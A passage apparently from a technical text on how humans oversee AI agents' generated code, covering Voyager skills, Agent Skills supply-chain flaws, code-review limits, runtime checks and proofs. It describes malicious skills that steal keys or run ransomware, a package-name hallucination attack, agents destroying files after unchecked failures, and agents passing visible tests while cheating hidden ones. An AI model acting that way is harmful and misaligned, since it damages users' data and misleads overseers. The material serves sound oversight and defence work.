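If a house stands between the character and the ore, and the way around is long enough, these settings let the character break through the walls. A reader couldn't tell this from the line that calls `mineBlock`. Chests are safe because they are on the library's list of blocks that the character must not break.

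A developer can turn off `canDig`, or mark an area where the penalty for breaking a block is so high that no route will include it. But the collectBlock plugin can undo either measure. It has its own movement settings, initially the defaults, and passes them to the pathfinder whenever a program calls the plugin. If the developer turns off digging only in the pathfinder, the next call to `mineBlock` turns it back on. The developer has to change the plugin's settings too, or set them to null so that the plugin leaves the pathfinder's settings alone. Voyager's setup code may also change some of these values, so a complete trace has to include it.

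According to its description, the *mineflayer-collectblock* plugin can also fetch a missing tool from a chest and store items in one when the character's inventory is full. In a world with several players, an overseer would want to know who owns those chests.

`exploreUntil` is harder to trace from the prompt. The function sends the character in some direction until it finds what it needs, but the prompt contains only the function's name, its arguments and a comment that the implementation is omitted. GPT-4 therefore writes programs that call a function whose code it has not seen, and an overseer who works from the prompt can't see that code either. The prompt also describes one of the arguments in two ways, as a maximum time in the function's definition and as a maximum distance in the instructions. If the model writes 32 to mean 32 blocks, it sets a time limit instead.

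### Agent Skills

Skill libraries have since become a common part of commercial agents. In October 2025 Anthropic released Agent Skills, an open format that packages each skill as a folder. A file named SKILL.md contains the skill's name, a description and plain-language instructions, and the folder may also contain scripts, which are ready-made programs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programming agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all support these skills.

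Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At the start, the model's context contains only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill. When a request matches a description, the model reads that skill's instructions. If the instructions mention a script, the model can run it with a one-line command, and only the script's output enters the context.

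The description therefore again determines which code the agent uses, and the model may have even less information about that code than in Voyager, where it receives the text of the retrieved skills. If an overseer asked the model what `fill_form.py` does, its answer might be based only on the instructions. But a script is the same every time, unlike code that the model writes for each task. Anthropic gives the example of a script that lists the fields of a PDF form. An overseer can review such a file once and then only has to make sure that nobody changes it.

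The format does not force a skill's description to match its code. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) gives the example of a skill described as reading some files and running a fixed analysis. Its code also reads an API key (a password for an online service) and sends it to an outside address. Other gaps are harmless, such as a description that mentions a summary report but doesn't name the file it is saved in.

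*SkillConsist* (2026) presents a tool for finding such mismatches and tests it on 633 skills in which human reviewers had marked 442 inconsistencies. These included described behaviour that was missing from the code and behaviour that was missing from the description. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) argues that a mismatch may have no effect on what an agent does. In one example, a skill's documentation specifies a number of iterations that the code does not enforce. This matters only if an agent runs that code or relies on the number.

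Agents can also write skills in this format. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies an agent's failures and proposes new skills or changes to old ones. It keeps a limited number of versions of the agent, and a new version replaces the weakest if it scores higher on a separate set of questions. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system raised accuracy on SealQA, a test of answering questions with unreliable search results, from 26.6% to 38.7%.

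The score measures outcomes, as Voyager's critic does, so a skill with an unwanted side effect could still enter the library. But EvoSkill stores each version in a system that tracks file changes, and a new version differs from its parent only in its skills and a few descriptive details, so an overseer can list exactly what changed.

### Flaws in published skills

Many people download skills instead of writing them, and estimates of how many are dangerous vary widely. Liu and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. Their software searched for suspicious patterns in code and instructions, and a language model then reviewed the flagged skills. The system judged that 26.1% of all the skills analysed had at least one vulnerability. On 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its warnings were right, and it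 found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The 11.5% of skills that contained scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as the rest.

"Vulnerability" here covers problems ranging from stolen passwords to a library without a fixed version number. To study the types more closely, the researchers used 1,218 skills. In 156 of them, a dependency had no fixed version, and 67 downloaded code from the internet and ran it. The researchers deliberately included many skills with rare problems, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are among published skills.

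The downloads matter most for tracing, because the code that will run is not in the folder. One script in the collection fetches an installer from a web address and runs it with full control of the computer, so an overseer could read every file in that skill without seeing the installer's code. In December 2025, security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated an example skill that was presented as a tool for making animated images but could silently download and run ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

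Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They gathered 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had labelled 6.0% to 46.8% of their skills as malicious or suspicious. The researchers then compared flagged skills with the projects they belonged to. For example, a skill that handles passwords looks less suspicious if it is part of an established password manager. Of 2,887 flagged skill-project pairs, only 15 still looked suspicious.

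These findings are compatible, because a skill can come from an honest project and still install whatever version of a library is newest. Holzbauer and colleagues measured whether the flagged behaviour fitted the project. That helps identify malicious authors, but an overseer cannot use it to predict what the code will do next month.

They also found a way for a skill to change after someone has approved it. Some marketplaces store only a link to the project that contains the skill. Seven of those projects had been abandoned in a way that would let an attacker take over their addresses and supply different code. This affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. Another 21,800 indexed skills were no longer at their listed addresses.

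### Missing and invented names

A program may also need something that nobody listed. For example, a script that begins with `import pdfplumber` needs a library for reading PDF files. The script works on the author's computer because the library is already installed there. On another computer, it may fail, or it may use a different version of the library and return slightly different text. Running the script in a fresh environment that contains only the declared software would reveal the missing dependency, but a test on the author's computer would not.

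Agent Skills' *Specification* says scripts should be self-contained or clearly document their dependencies. But the field for required software is optional, and the official validator checks only the opening fields of SKILL.md and the naming rules. A skill can therefore pass with an incomplete list of dependencies.

Language models also invent names. GPT-4 sometimes called functions that Voyager did not have, and one of its programs tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The program stopped with an error. Given the error message, GPT-4 wrote a new version that made a wooden axe.

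An invented package name can do much more damage if the agent installs libraries from a public registry, where anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker could ask a model for many programs, note which nonexistent packages it tends to import, and publish harmful code under one of those names. The next agent to invent that name would install the attacker's package without an error, and the import line would look ordinary. Checking that the package exists would not help, because the attacker would already have published it.

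The safest solution is to let programs use only packages that someone has already approved. Anthropic does this for skills that run through its API, which have no network access and can't install anything during a run, so an invented package name only causes an error. In Claude Code, by contrast, skills have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

### A procedure for tracing

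An overseer can trace a program before approving it in six steps:

1. **List the calls.** Software can extract them from the program's syntax tree. If the program assembles a function's name while it runs, the list will be incomplete, so it is simplest to reject such programs.
2. **Find the code behind each name.** The overseer should use the installed files, since a prompt or manual may show something else, as with `mineBlock`. They then repeat both steps for the calls inside that code. A branch of the tree ends at a neural network, a remote service or a library that the overseer has decided to trust.
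3. **Fix the versions.** A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages need. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends lockfiles for scripts, and advises companies to keep an inventory of their skills and watch for changes in them.
4. **Record networks and settings.** For a network, this means saving a copy of the weights and the settings that affect its output, such as a confidence threshold. The system should record settings during the run too, because a library may replace them, as collectBlock does with the movement settings.
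5. **Log the calls while the program runs.** The log should include the values that the program passes to each function and any physical effects. If the character breaks a block of a house, the overseer can look up which function did it and add that function to the list if it was missing.
6. **Recheck the callers after a change.** If someone changes a function, every skill that calls it needs another check, including skills that reach it only through other skills.

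Software can do part of the comparison between descriptions and code. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system that identifies which of 29 capabilities a skill declares and which its code and instructions use. An overseer can then start with the differences. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes working backwards from the log of a failed run, first finding the suspicious actions and then looking for the parts of a skill that led to them.

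Rechecking callers is easy to forget when the library is large, but fingerprints can automate it. A hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short code that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the text does. If a skill $f$ calls the functions $g_1$ to $g_n$, its fingerprint is

$$h(f) = H\big(\text{text of } f,\; h(g_1), \ldots, h(g_n)\big)$$

When an overseer approves a skill, the system saves its fingerprint. Before each run, the system recalculates the fingerprint and refuses to run the skill if the two differ. Suppose the agent rewrites `craftWoodenPickaxe` so that it takes wood from the nearest building. The stone-mining skill calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`, so its fingerprint changes even though its own text stays the same. The fingerprint of every skill that calls the stone-mining skill changes too.

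Voyager's library seems to contain such a rewrite. Wang and colleagues print one skill under the label `smeltFiveRawIronV2`, which suggests an earlier version, but the function itself is still called `smeltFiveRawIron`. An older skill that calls this function would contain the same line whichever version ran.

The system must calculate each function's fingerprint before those of its callers. This is impossible if two functions call each other, unless the system treats them as a single unit. Voyager's prompt forbids recursive functions, which call themselves, so this problem should rarely occur there. The fingerprint can also include settings and network weights if they are in files.

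How far a reviewer can follow the dependency tree is limited by the effort it takes. Reading all of Mineflayer for every program would be too much work, so a reviewer can read one version, note that it breaks and places blocks, and reuse that note until the version changes. For some libraries, a mathematical proof can replace part of the review.

Remote services don't fit this scheme, because the overseer has no file to fingerprint and the provider can change the service between calls. The program can check each reply before using it, for example by rejecting a price outside a plausible range. The system can also send the service a fixed set of test questions every day and, if the answers change, suspend the skills that depend on that service.

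## Reading the program, and when it is too long to read

Once an overseer knows what each function does, they can read the program that calls those functions and predict its effects. For a short program, the review has four steps:

1. State the expected effect before reading the code: what should be different afterwards, with numbers where possible.
2. Find every call that changes the world, such as one that moves an arm, deletes a file or sends a payment.
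3. Follow the conditions that lead to each of these calls. This means working backwards through the loops, the `if` tests and the lines that produce the values the call receives.
4. Check the failure branches. For every step that can fail, work out what the next line does after a failure.

People easily overlook missing failure branches, because there is no text to look at. *Best Practices for Code Review*, a guide from SmartBear, which sells review software, recommends checklists because omissions are the hardest defects to find.

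### A rename that destroyed 883 files

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked the agent to rename several hundred images and keep the number in each name. The user's report on the company's forum, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes a loop that would look roughly like this:

```bash
for f in old_*.jpg; do
  [[ $f =~ _([0-9]+) ]]
  mv "$f" "new_${BASH_REMATCH[1]}.jpg"
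done
```

The loop goes through the files one by one. Its second line searches the file's name for an underscore followed by digits. The third line renames the file, using the digits that the search found, which should be in the variable `BASH_REMATCH`. The text looks right, and in bash, a common program for running such commands, it is right. But the user's Mac ran it in zsh, a similar program with slightly different rules. Documentation in the archive of the Zsh Mailing List explains that zsh fills `BASH_REMATCH` only if someone has turned on an option for it. Otherwise the variable stays empty:

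| Old name | New name in bash | New name in zsh |
|---|---|---|
| `old_0001.jpg` | `new_0001.jpg` | `new_.jpg` |
| `old_0002.jpg` | `new_0002.jpg` | `new_.jpg` |

Each renamed file replaced the one before it, and 883 images became one.

The four steps would probably have caught this. The expected effect is 883 files before and 883 after, all with different names. Only `mv` changes anything. Working backwards from it, the reviewer sees that the new name depends on `BASH_REMATCH` and has to ask which program sets that variable. The script also has no failure branch, so `mv` runs whether or not the search found any digits. Even in bash, `old_front.jpg` and `old_back.jpg` would both become `new_.jpg`.

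A Cursor employee who replied to the report advised a dry run, in which the loop prints the `mv` commands without carrying them out. If $F$ is the set of files and $t(f)$ is the new name of file $f$, the list is safe only if

$$|\{t(f) : f \in F\}| = |F|$$

and no other file already has one of the new names. In words, there must be as many different new names as files. The dry run has to use the same interpreter as the real one, since in bash it would print 883 different names. The option `mv -n`, which refuses to overwrite a file, would have limited the damage to one badly named image.

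A better-known loss has a less certain cause. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one file. Gupta thought that because the folder didn't exist, Windows had given each file the folder's name in turn. But he added that he had used AI to work this out, and commenters on frontpage, a site that mirrors a technology forum, disputed it. One wrote that Windows does not move several files to a single name. Another noted that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that no such file appeared in the output. Whatever happened to the files, the agent's sequence of commands had no branch for failure.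 Checking that the folder existed before moving anything would have stopped the agent in time.

### How much human reviewers catch

People find fewer defects when they read code faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found this effect in two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work, even after accounting for the developers' ability. Those who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. At 200 lines an hour, the 37-line program for grasping a red cube in CaP-X would take about 11 minutes to read.

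Based on a study of a programming team at Cisco, SmartBear recommends reading at most 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for no more than an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* concludes from such data that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Such studies measure defects found per line, so part of the drop in defects found at high speed may come from simple code, which people read quickly and which has fewer defects. SmartBear also says a careful review finds 70% to 90% of defects, but it has a product to sell, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Kemerer and Paulk's result.

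Attention also falls over the course of a review. Programmers usually review a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to one or more files. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each covered several files. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file, so ten additional files lowered them by about 60%. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

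File position had a smaller effect on bugs that escaped review. Of the files in first position, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Pull requests of around ten files did best, and very small ones did worse, possibly because reviewers saw too little of the surrounding code. A reviewer of an agent's one-line program also sees too little if most of the program's behaviour is in a library. Review software usually lists files alphabetically, so an overseer can improve on the default by starting with the files that contain calls that change things outside the program.

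*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. It also cites a classification of more than 1,400 changes that programmers made in response to reviews. Three quarters made the code easier to maintain, and a quarter concerned what the code did. Maintenance hardly matters for a program that an agent runs once and discards, so an overseer depends on reviews finding problems with what the program does, which ordinary reviews find less often.

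### Approving one command after another

Users of coding agents often approve commands one at a time, and they approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for the company's own coding agent. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

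Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and once per session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that the testers had caught, so the two together would have blocked just under 90%.

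The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the classifier. But the gap is so wide that neither point is likely to reverse it. The study can't show how well the testers or the classifier would judge a command like the rename loop, which doesn't look dangerous.

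When the agent presented plans instead of single commands, users rejected 39% of them. Some of those users probably just preferred another approach, but they had at least read the plan. A program that covers a whole task resembles a plan, so it may get a closer reading than fifty separate commands would. But nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added standing permissions for shell commands, and most of these permissions let any program in a language such as Python run without a prompt, which removes the chance to read it first.

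Human review is declining among AI developers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as on pull requests at the start of 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no sign of AI use. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline in comments, but reviewers were also less likely to review AI-assisted changes at all, typically by about eight percentage points.

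### Reviews by models

If people can't keep up, a model could read the programs for them. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how many real defects such reviewers find. They took bugs that programmers had fixed, traced the faulty lines to the pull request that introduced them, and had model reviewers examine that pull request. Across 174 cases, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs.

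Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the bugs it was tested on, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches. Serious bugs were easier to find, at least for the two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which caught almost half of them when they could criticise and revise their own reviews. Newer models presumably do better. Reviewers may also catch more bugs than their detection rates suggest, because finding a different bug in the same pull request counts only as a useful comment. Pereira and colleagues recommend using these reviewers to assist people, not to decide on their own which changes are accepted.

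*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models reviewing code changes still missed many defects over several rounds of discussion and revision. Models also reject correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models did so often, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. An overseer who receives many false alarms may start to approve flagged code without checking it, as users do with permission prompts.

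Combining people and models does not automatically help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. The reviews changed what the experts paid attention to. They found more minor problems but did not find additional serious ones or save time.

The classifier's 89% and the reviewers' one third are compatible because the classifier judged single commands that were clearly dangerous, while the reviewers had to find one ordinary mistake in a change that could span many files. A developer could therefore have a model screen every command and have people read only the programs whose effects nobody can undo.

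### Measuring how readable a program is

Researchers often call a program interpretable because it is a program, sometimes printing an example and explaining it. Bashir (2024), in *LINT*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, objects that a neural network can also be written as a program, so the form guarantees nothing. The thesis proposes a score, the LLM-based interpretability score, which uses three separate instances of a language model:

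1. The first receives a program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in ordinary language.
2. The second receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to write the program again.
3. The third checks that the explanation is not a set of step-by-step coding instructions.

The check is necessary because the first model could otherwise dictate the code line by line, and any program would get a perfect score. If $E$ is the explanation step and $R$ the reconstruction step, the score of a program $p$ is

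$$\mathrm{LINT}(p) = \mathrm{sim}\big(p,\; R(E(p))\big)$$

where sim measures how similarly the two programs behave. For programs that play a game, this can mean comparing the actions they choose or the outcomes of their matches.

Bashir tested the score on ordinary programming problems and on programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The tests used *obfuscation*, which makes a program's text harder to understand without changing what the program does, for example by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones, tangling the order of the steps or adding useless code. Bashir tested the game programs in their original form and with two levels of useless code. Scores fell as the obfuscation increased, both for programs produced by a search algorithm and for programs written by people.

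This shows that the score detects deliberate damage to a program's readability, but not that it would rank two ordinary programs as human readers would. A model might also recognise a well-known program from its training data and rebuild it from memory, a problem the thesis discusses. And as models improve, they may correctly explain code that no person could follow, so a high score would become weaker evidence that people can read the program.

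Readability is also different from correctness. A model would probably explain the rename loop as giving each file a new name while keeping its number, and another model could easily write a working loop from that explanation. If Bashir's method compared the two loops in bash, the rename loop would score very well. Only a comparison in zsh would show that the explanation is wrong.

Bashir considers studies with human readers the gold standard but found no systematic ones for programs of this kind, probably because they are slow and expensive. For ordinary code, eye-tracking studies that Rahman and colleagues cite found that developers look mostly at function calls, then at loops and conditions. This suggests that a misleading function name could do a lot of harm, although the studies measured where people looked, not what they understood.

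A more direct test would be to have people read the program and predict what the agent will do. Comparing their accuracy with that of people who had seen only the task would measure how much the program's text helps. For the rename loop, they could simply be asked what the second file will be called.

### The zombie that still had its hit points

Even readable code doesn't help if there is too much of it to read. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a case from a contest in which AI coding agents translate NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of code, from C into JavaScript. Whoever has to judge the translated game faces the same reading problem, although the game is not an agent's plan of action.

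The contest scores each version on 88 recorded games, half of them secret. After every keypress, about 22,000 in all, the new version should draw the same screen as the original. The scoring software also tracks the game's random numbers to check that every hidden dice roll matches.

In one of the public games, a knight's pony bites a kobold zombie. The zombie disappears, and the pony moves into its square. Two contestants, Xeophon and Lockwo, draw these screens correctly. Xeophon is the work of an agent that Florian Brand runs with OpenAI's Codex. Shortened and with simpler names, its code for the kill is:

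```javascript
d(1, 2);
setMessage(`The ${targetName} is destroyed!`);
rnd(level + 1);
monsters = monsters.filter(m => m !== target);
```

The first line rolls the dice for the damage, and the third line draws another random number. The program uses neither result, but the draws keep the sequence of random numbers in step with the original game. The last line deletes the zombie without checking its hit points, which measure how much more damage a creature can take. The program reaches this code through a condition that applies only to saddled ponies.

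Lockwo, which Owen Lockwood built with an agent, has code for fights in general. Shortened in the same way, it is:

```javascript
defender.hp -= d(dice, sides);
if (defender.hp < 1) {
  killMonster(defender);
  grow_up(attacker, defender);
}
```

Here the damage reduces the zombie's hit points, the zombie dies because it has none left, and the pony grows stronger from the kill. The screen shows none of this, but the recorded values differ:

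| After the bite | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points when it disappears | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A pony that never grows may later die in a fight it should have survived, and from then on the screens would differ too.

Lockwood avoided such errors by giving the agent more to match than the screens. He changed the original game to record hidden facts after every keypress, including each monster's position, hit points and tameness, and he had the JavaScript version record the same facts. He then used a comparison tool, which he calls his oracle, to find the first keypress at which the two records disagreed. It reported the monster, the fact, both values and the nearby place in the original code. For Xeophon's zombie, the report would have shown 0 hit points expected and 2 found. This gives the agent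 a reason to repair the fight itself instead of just patching the picture, as it could if it saw only a wrong screen.

On 14 July, Xeophon led the contest's category for agents. Its score on the public games was nearly perfect, but it did much worse on the secret ones. Lockwo was fourth, but its public and secret scores were much closer together. In one secret game, Xeophon put a monster called a grid bug three squares from its correct position. The monster stayed in the dark for sixty keypresses, so the screens did not show the mistake. Lockwo had the monster in the right square throughout.

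The comparison tool probably explains part of this difference, but Lockwood's agent also worked through the original game function by function, with the source code at hand, and a check rejected changes that made earlier results worse. With only two contestants, nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

Anyone who read Xeophon's zombie code would reject it. But Xeophon contains about 130,000 lines. At Kemerer and Paulk's rate, reading them would take

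$$\frac{130{,}000 \text{ lines}}{200 \text{ lines per hour}} = 650 \text{ hours}$$

or more than 16 working weeks of 40 hours. At the fastest speed that SmartBear considers acceptable, 500 lines an hour, it would still take 260 hours. The agent added roughly 3,500 lines on each active day, which is 17.5 hours of reading at the slower rate, so a single careful reviewer would fall further behind every day. And after all that reading, the reviewer might still have missed close to half of the defects.

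Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compares reading a large program to understanding a network. In both cases, a person can inspect any single part but not the whole. However, people can search a large program by meaning, which gives it an advantage over a network. To find out whether fights work properly, a reviewer can list every line that removes a monster and check whether the removal depends on hit points. This search is the second step of the review procedure, and it works on a program of any length, provided the reviewer already knows which effect to look for.

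### Whether tests can replace reading

In July 2026 the programmers Andrew Kelley and Jarred Sumner argued in public about whether tests are enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of code that nobody has reviewed. Sumner had used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language. According to Bau, most programmers think this can work if the tests are good. A computer can repeat tests after every change, without tiring as a person would after an hour or fifty prompts.

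Xeophon illustrates the main difficulty. Its agent had thousands of screens to test against, and its code passed almost all of the public tests. Agents also often write their own tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that such tests can run and pass but be worse at catching faults than tests written by people.

Some AI safety researchers have argued more generally that repeated testing is inadequate unless people understand the code. Real specifications leave many requirements unstated, and programmers discover some of them only as they work. Programming seems to have clear right answers partly because coding competitions use automatic checkers. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass will remove the errors those tests reveal, but it may leave others in places nobody checks.

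They are most worried about safety research, because people tend to investigate disappointing results and accept welcome ones. Suppose an agent writes the code for an experiment on a new safety method, and a mistake in the scoring makes the method look better than it is. The tests pass because they check only that data flows through the program correctly. A researcher who was hoping for the result has little reason to look further. Users of most software would eventually notice such a mistake, but in AI safety, people might notice only after a company had released a dangerous system.

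Some measurements support this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. SpecBench compares coding agents' success on checks they can see with their success on hidden ones. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the code. However, newer models generally cheat less than older ones on the same benchmark. Whether this improvement is enough depends on how quickly people give them longer and harder tasks.

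Bau argues that when a program is too long to review, people should review its instrumentation, the code that records what the program does internally. Someone has to decide which hidden facts matter, have the program record them, and set up an alarm for violations. This takes judgement, and people still have to understand what must be true of the program, even if they don't read every line. Even people who insist on reading the code recommend concentrating on the most important parts.

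Lockwood's tool compares only the facts that he chose to record. It also needs the original game as a reference, and a robot in a new kitchen has no original to match. An overseer can still write rules that need no reference. For NetHack, one rule could be

$$\text{if a monster dies in a fight, its hit points are } \le 0$$

and Xeophon would break it at the moment when the zombie disappears. For a robot, a rule could require that the gripper holds an object before the arm begins to lift. Such a rule detects a violation only in the runs that someone records, while a formal proof could cover every run.

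The instrumentation also has to be trustworthy. In Lockwood's set-up, the JavaScript version reports its own hidden state, so a careless or dishonest agent could make it report 0 hit points for a zombie that still has 2. A person should therefore read the recording code line by line, and the agent should not be able to change it afterwards. If that code and the calls that change the world made up 2% of a program the size of Xeophon, reading them would take 13 hours, compared with 650 for the whole program.

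## Restricting and proving what a program can do

Software can check a generated program before it runs. Recorded runs can also show errors, such as a robot raising its arm with an empty gripper, but only after the arm has moved. Before a run, software can search the program's text for a forbidden call, reject a value of the wrong type, or prove that no run of the program breaks a rule. These checks work because every line of code has a fixed meaning. A neural network's weights are much harder to check in advance. No particular weight moves the arm, so a developer cannot forbid a movement by deleting one. Developers mostly have to check the network's actions one by one as it produces them.

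### What no checker can do

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it follows a rule about what it does, if some programs follow the rule and others break it. Such a rule concerns a *semantic* property, which depends on a program's behavior and not on how someone wrote it. "Enters the marked zone" is a semantic property, while "contains the word `import`" is not.

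The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program eventually finishes or runs forever. Suppose a function `halts` always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that calls `halts` on its own text, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

Now take a robot program of two lines, where `calculate` stands for any program that does only arithmetic:

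```python
calculate()
robot.enter_zone()
```

The robot enters the zone if `calculate` finishes, and stays out if `calculate` runs forever. A perfect checker for the rule "never enter the zone" would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same trick works for any other semantic property, with a program that has the property in place of the second line. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the second line has to be a program that lacks it.)

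The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every program, so a developer can avoid it by accepting fewer programs. In a language where every loop has a maximum number of passes and functions cannot call themselves, every program finishes as long as its primitives do, and the trick no longer works. The robot that searched for an apple would need a line such as `for i in range(400)` instead of its unlimited `while` loop.

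Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program. A checker can be useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as it never approves a harmful program. For example, it could reject every program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones.

### Five kinds of check

Developers can combine several kinds of check. From the weakest to the strongest, they are roughly these:

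| Check | Example of a rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Banned constructs | No `import` and no `exec` | Harmful use of permitted functions |
| Types and permissions | This program may use the camera but not the arm | A wrong value of the right type |
| Run-time checks inside primitives | `move_forward` refuses to enter the zone | Wrong sensor readings, or a stop halfway through a task |
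| Tracking where data came from | No payments to an account number found in an email | Mistakes in trusted data |
| Proof against a specification | No run of this program enters the zone | Anything the specification leaves out or wrongly assumes |

The text check in Code as Policies relies on a list of banned constructs, which mistakenly omits the built-in function `open`. A list of permitted constructs is safer, because anything left off it by mistake is forbidden.

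A type is a kind of value, such as a number or text. If `set_speed` accepts only values of a type called `MetresPerSecond`, a type checker can reject a program that passes it a distance, without running the program. But the type checker would still accept a speed of 50 metres per second, which is far too fast for a kitchen robot.

Permissions limit which functions a program can call. A program that counts cups, for example, needs the camera but not the arm. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan machine maintenance, describes two such systems, Progent and IPIGuard. Progent provides a language for writing permissions and prevents attacks from widening them unnoticed. IPIGuard plans which tool calls may follow from which others and rejects any call outside that plan.

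### A robot that must stay out of a marked zone

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and yellow tape 5 metres from its starting point marks a zone that it must never enter. The robot's body extends 0.3 metres in front of its centre. A developer can put a run-time check inside the primitive that moves the robot:

```python
def move_forward(distance):
    front = get_position() + distance + 0.3
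    if front >= zone_start:
        raise ZoneError
    drive(distance)
```

Here `get_position` estimates how far the robot's centre is from the start, and `zone_start` is the position of the tape. If the move would bring the front of the robot to the tape, the function stops the program with an error. The check applies to every program that calls `move_forward`, even one that nobody has read, and it would work just as well if a neural network chose the moves. But it has no effect on a program that drives the robot with a different function, such as `set_velocity`. It can also stop the robot at a bad moment, for example while it is carrying a tray of hot soup.

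A proof has to cover every moment of every run. If $p(t)$ is the true position of the robot's centre at time $t$, the proof obligation, the statement that someone has to prove, is

$$p(t) + 0.3 < 5 \quad \text{for all } t$$

Take this program, which drives until the robot sees an apple or gets close to the tape:

```python
x = 0
while x + 0.5 <= 4.4 and not detect_object("apple"):
    move_forward(0.5)
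    x = x + 0.5
```

Nobody can prove anything about the robot's position without an assumption about `move_forward`. Suppose engineers have measured that `move_forward(0.5)` never moves the robot more than 0.52 metres. The proof then uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass:

$$x \le 4.4 \quad \text{and} \quad p \le 1.04\,x$$

Both $x$ and $p$ start at 0. Each pass adds 0.5 to $x$ and at most 0.52 to $p$, which is 1.04 times as much. A pass starts only if the new $x$ will be at most 4.4. The robot's centre therefore never gets beyond 1.04 × 4.4 = 4.576 metres, nor its front beyond 4.876 metres, about 12 centimetres short of the tape. This holds whatever the apple detector returns, so a detection error cannot send the robot into the zone.

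A mistake about the tape's position can still let the robot enter the zone. Suppose the robot finds the tape with its camera, and the program sets its limit to `zone_start - 0.6` instead of 4.4. If a shadow makes the camera place the tape at 6 metres instead of 5, the limit becomes 5.4. The robot drives to 5 metres, and its front ends up 30 centimetres inside the real zone. The run-time check allows every move because it uses the same wrong number. The proof still holds, but only for a zone that starts at 6 metres.

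Other errors affect the two methods differently:

| What goes wrong | Run-time check | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The program's limit is a metre too high | Stops the robot before the tape | Fails, so the program never runs |
| Someone pushes the robot forward | Blocks the next move if the position estimate includes the push | Misses it, because the proof assumes that only the program moves the robot |
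| The position estimate is a metre too low | Misses it | Still holds, because this program counts its own steps |
| The camera places the tape a metre too far away | Misses it | Misses it |

To protect against the camera error, engineers could measure the zone by hand and store its coordinates, or install a pressure mat that cuts the motor's power. A plausibility check might also help. *ConfGuard* accepts a value only if it is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. A similar check for the corridor could reject a camera reading in which the tape appears to have moved a metre since the previous image.

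### CaMeL

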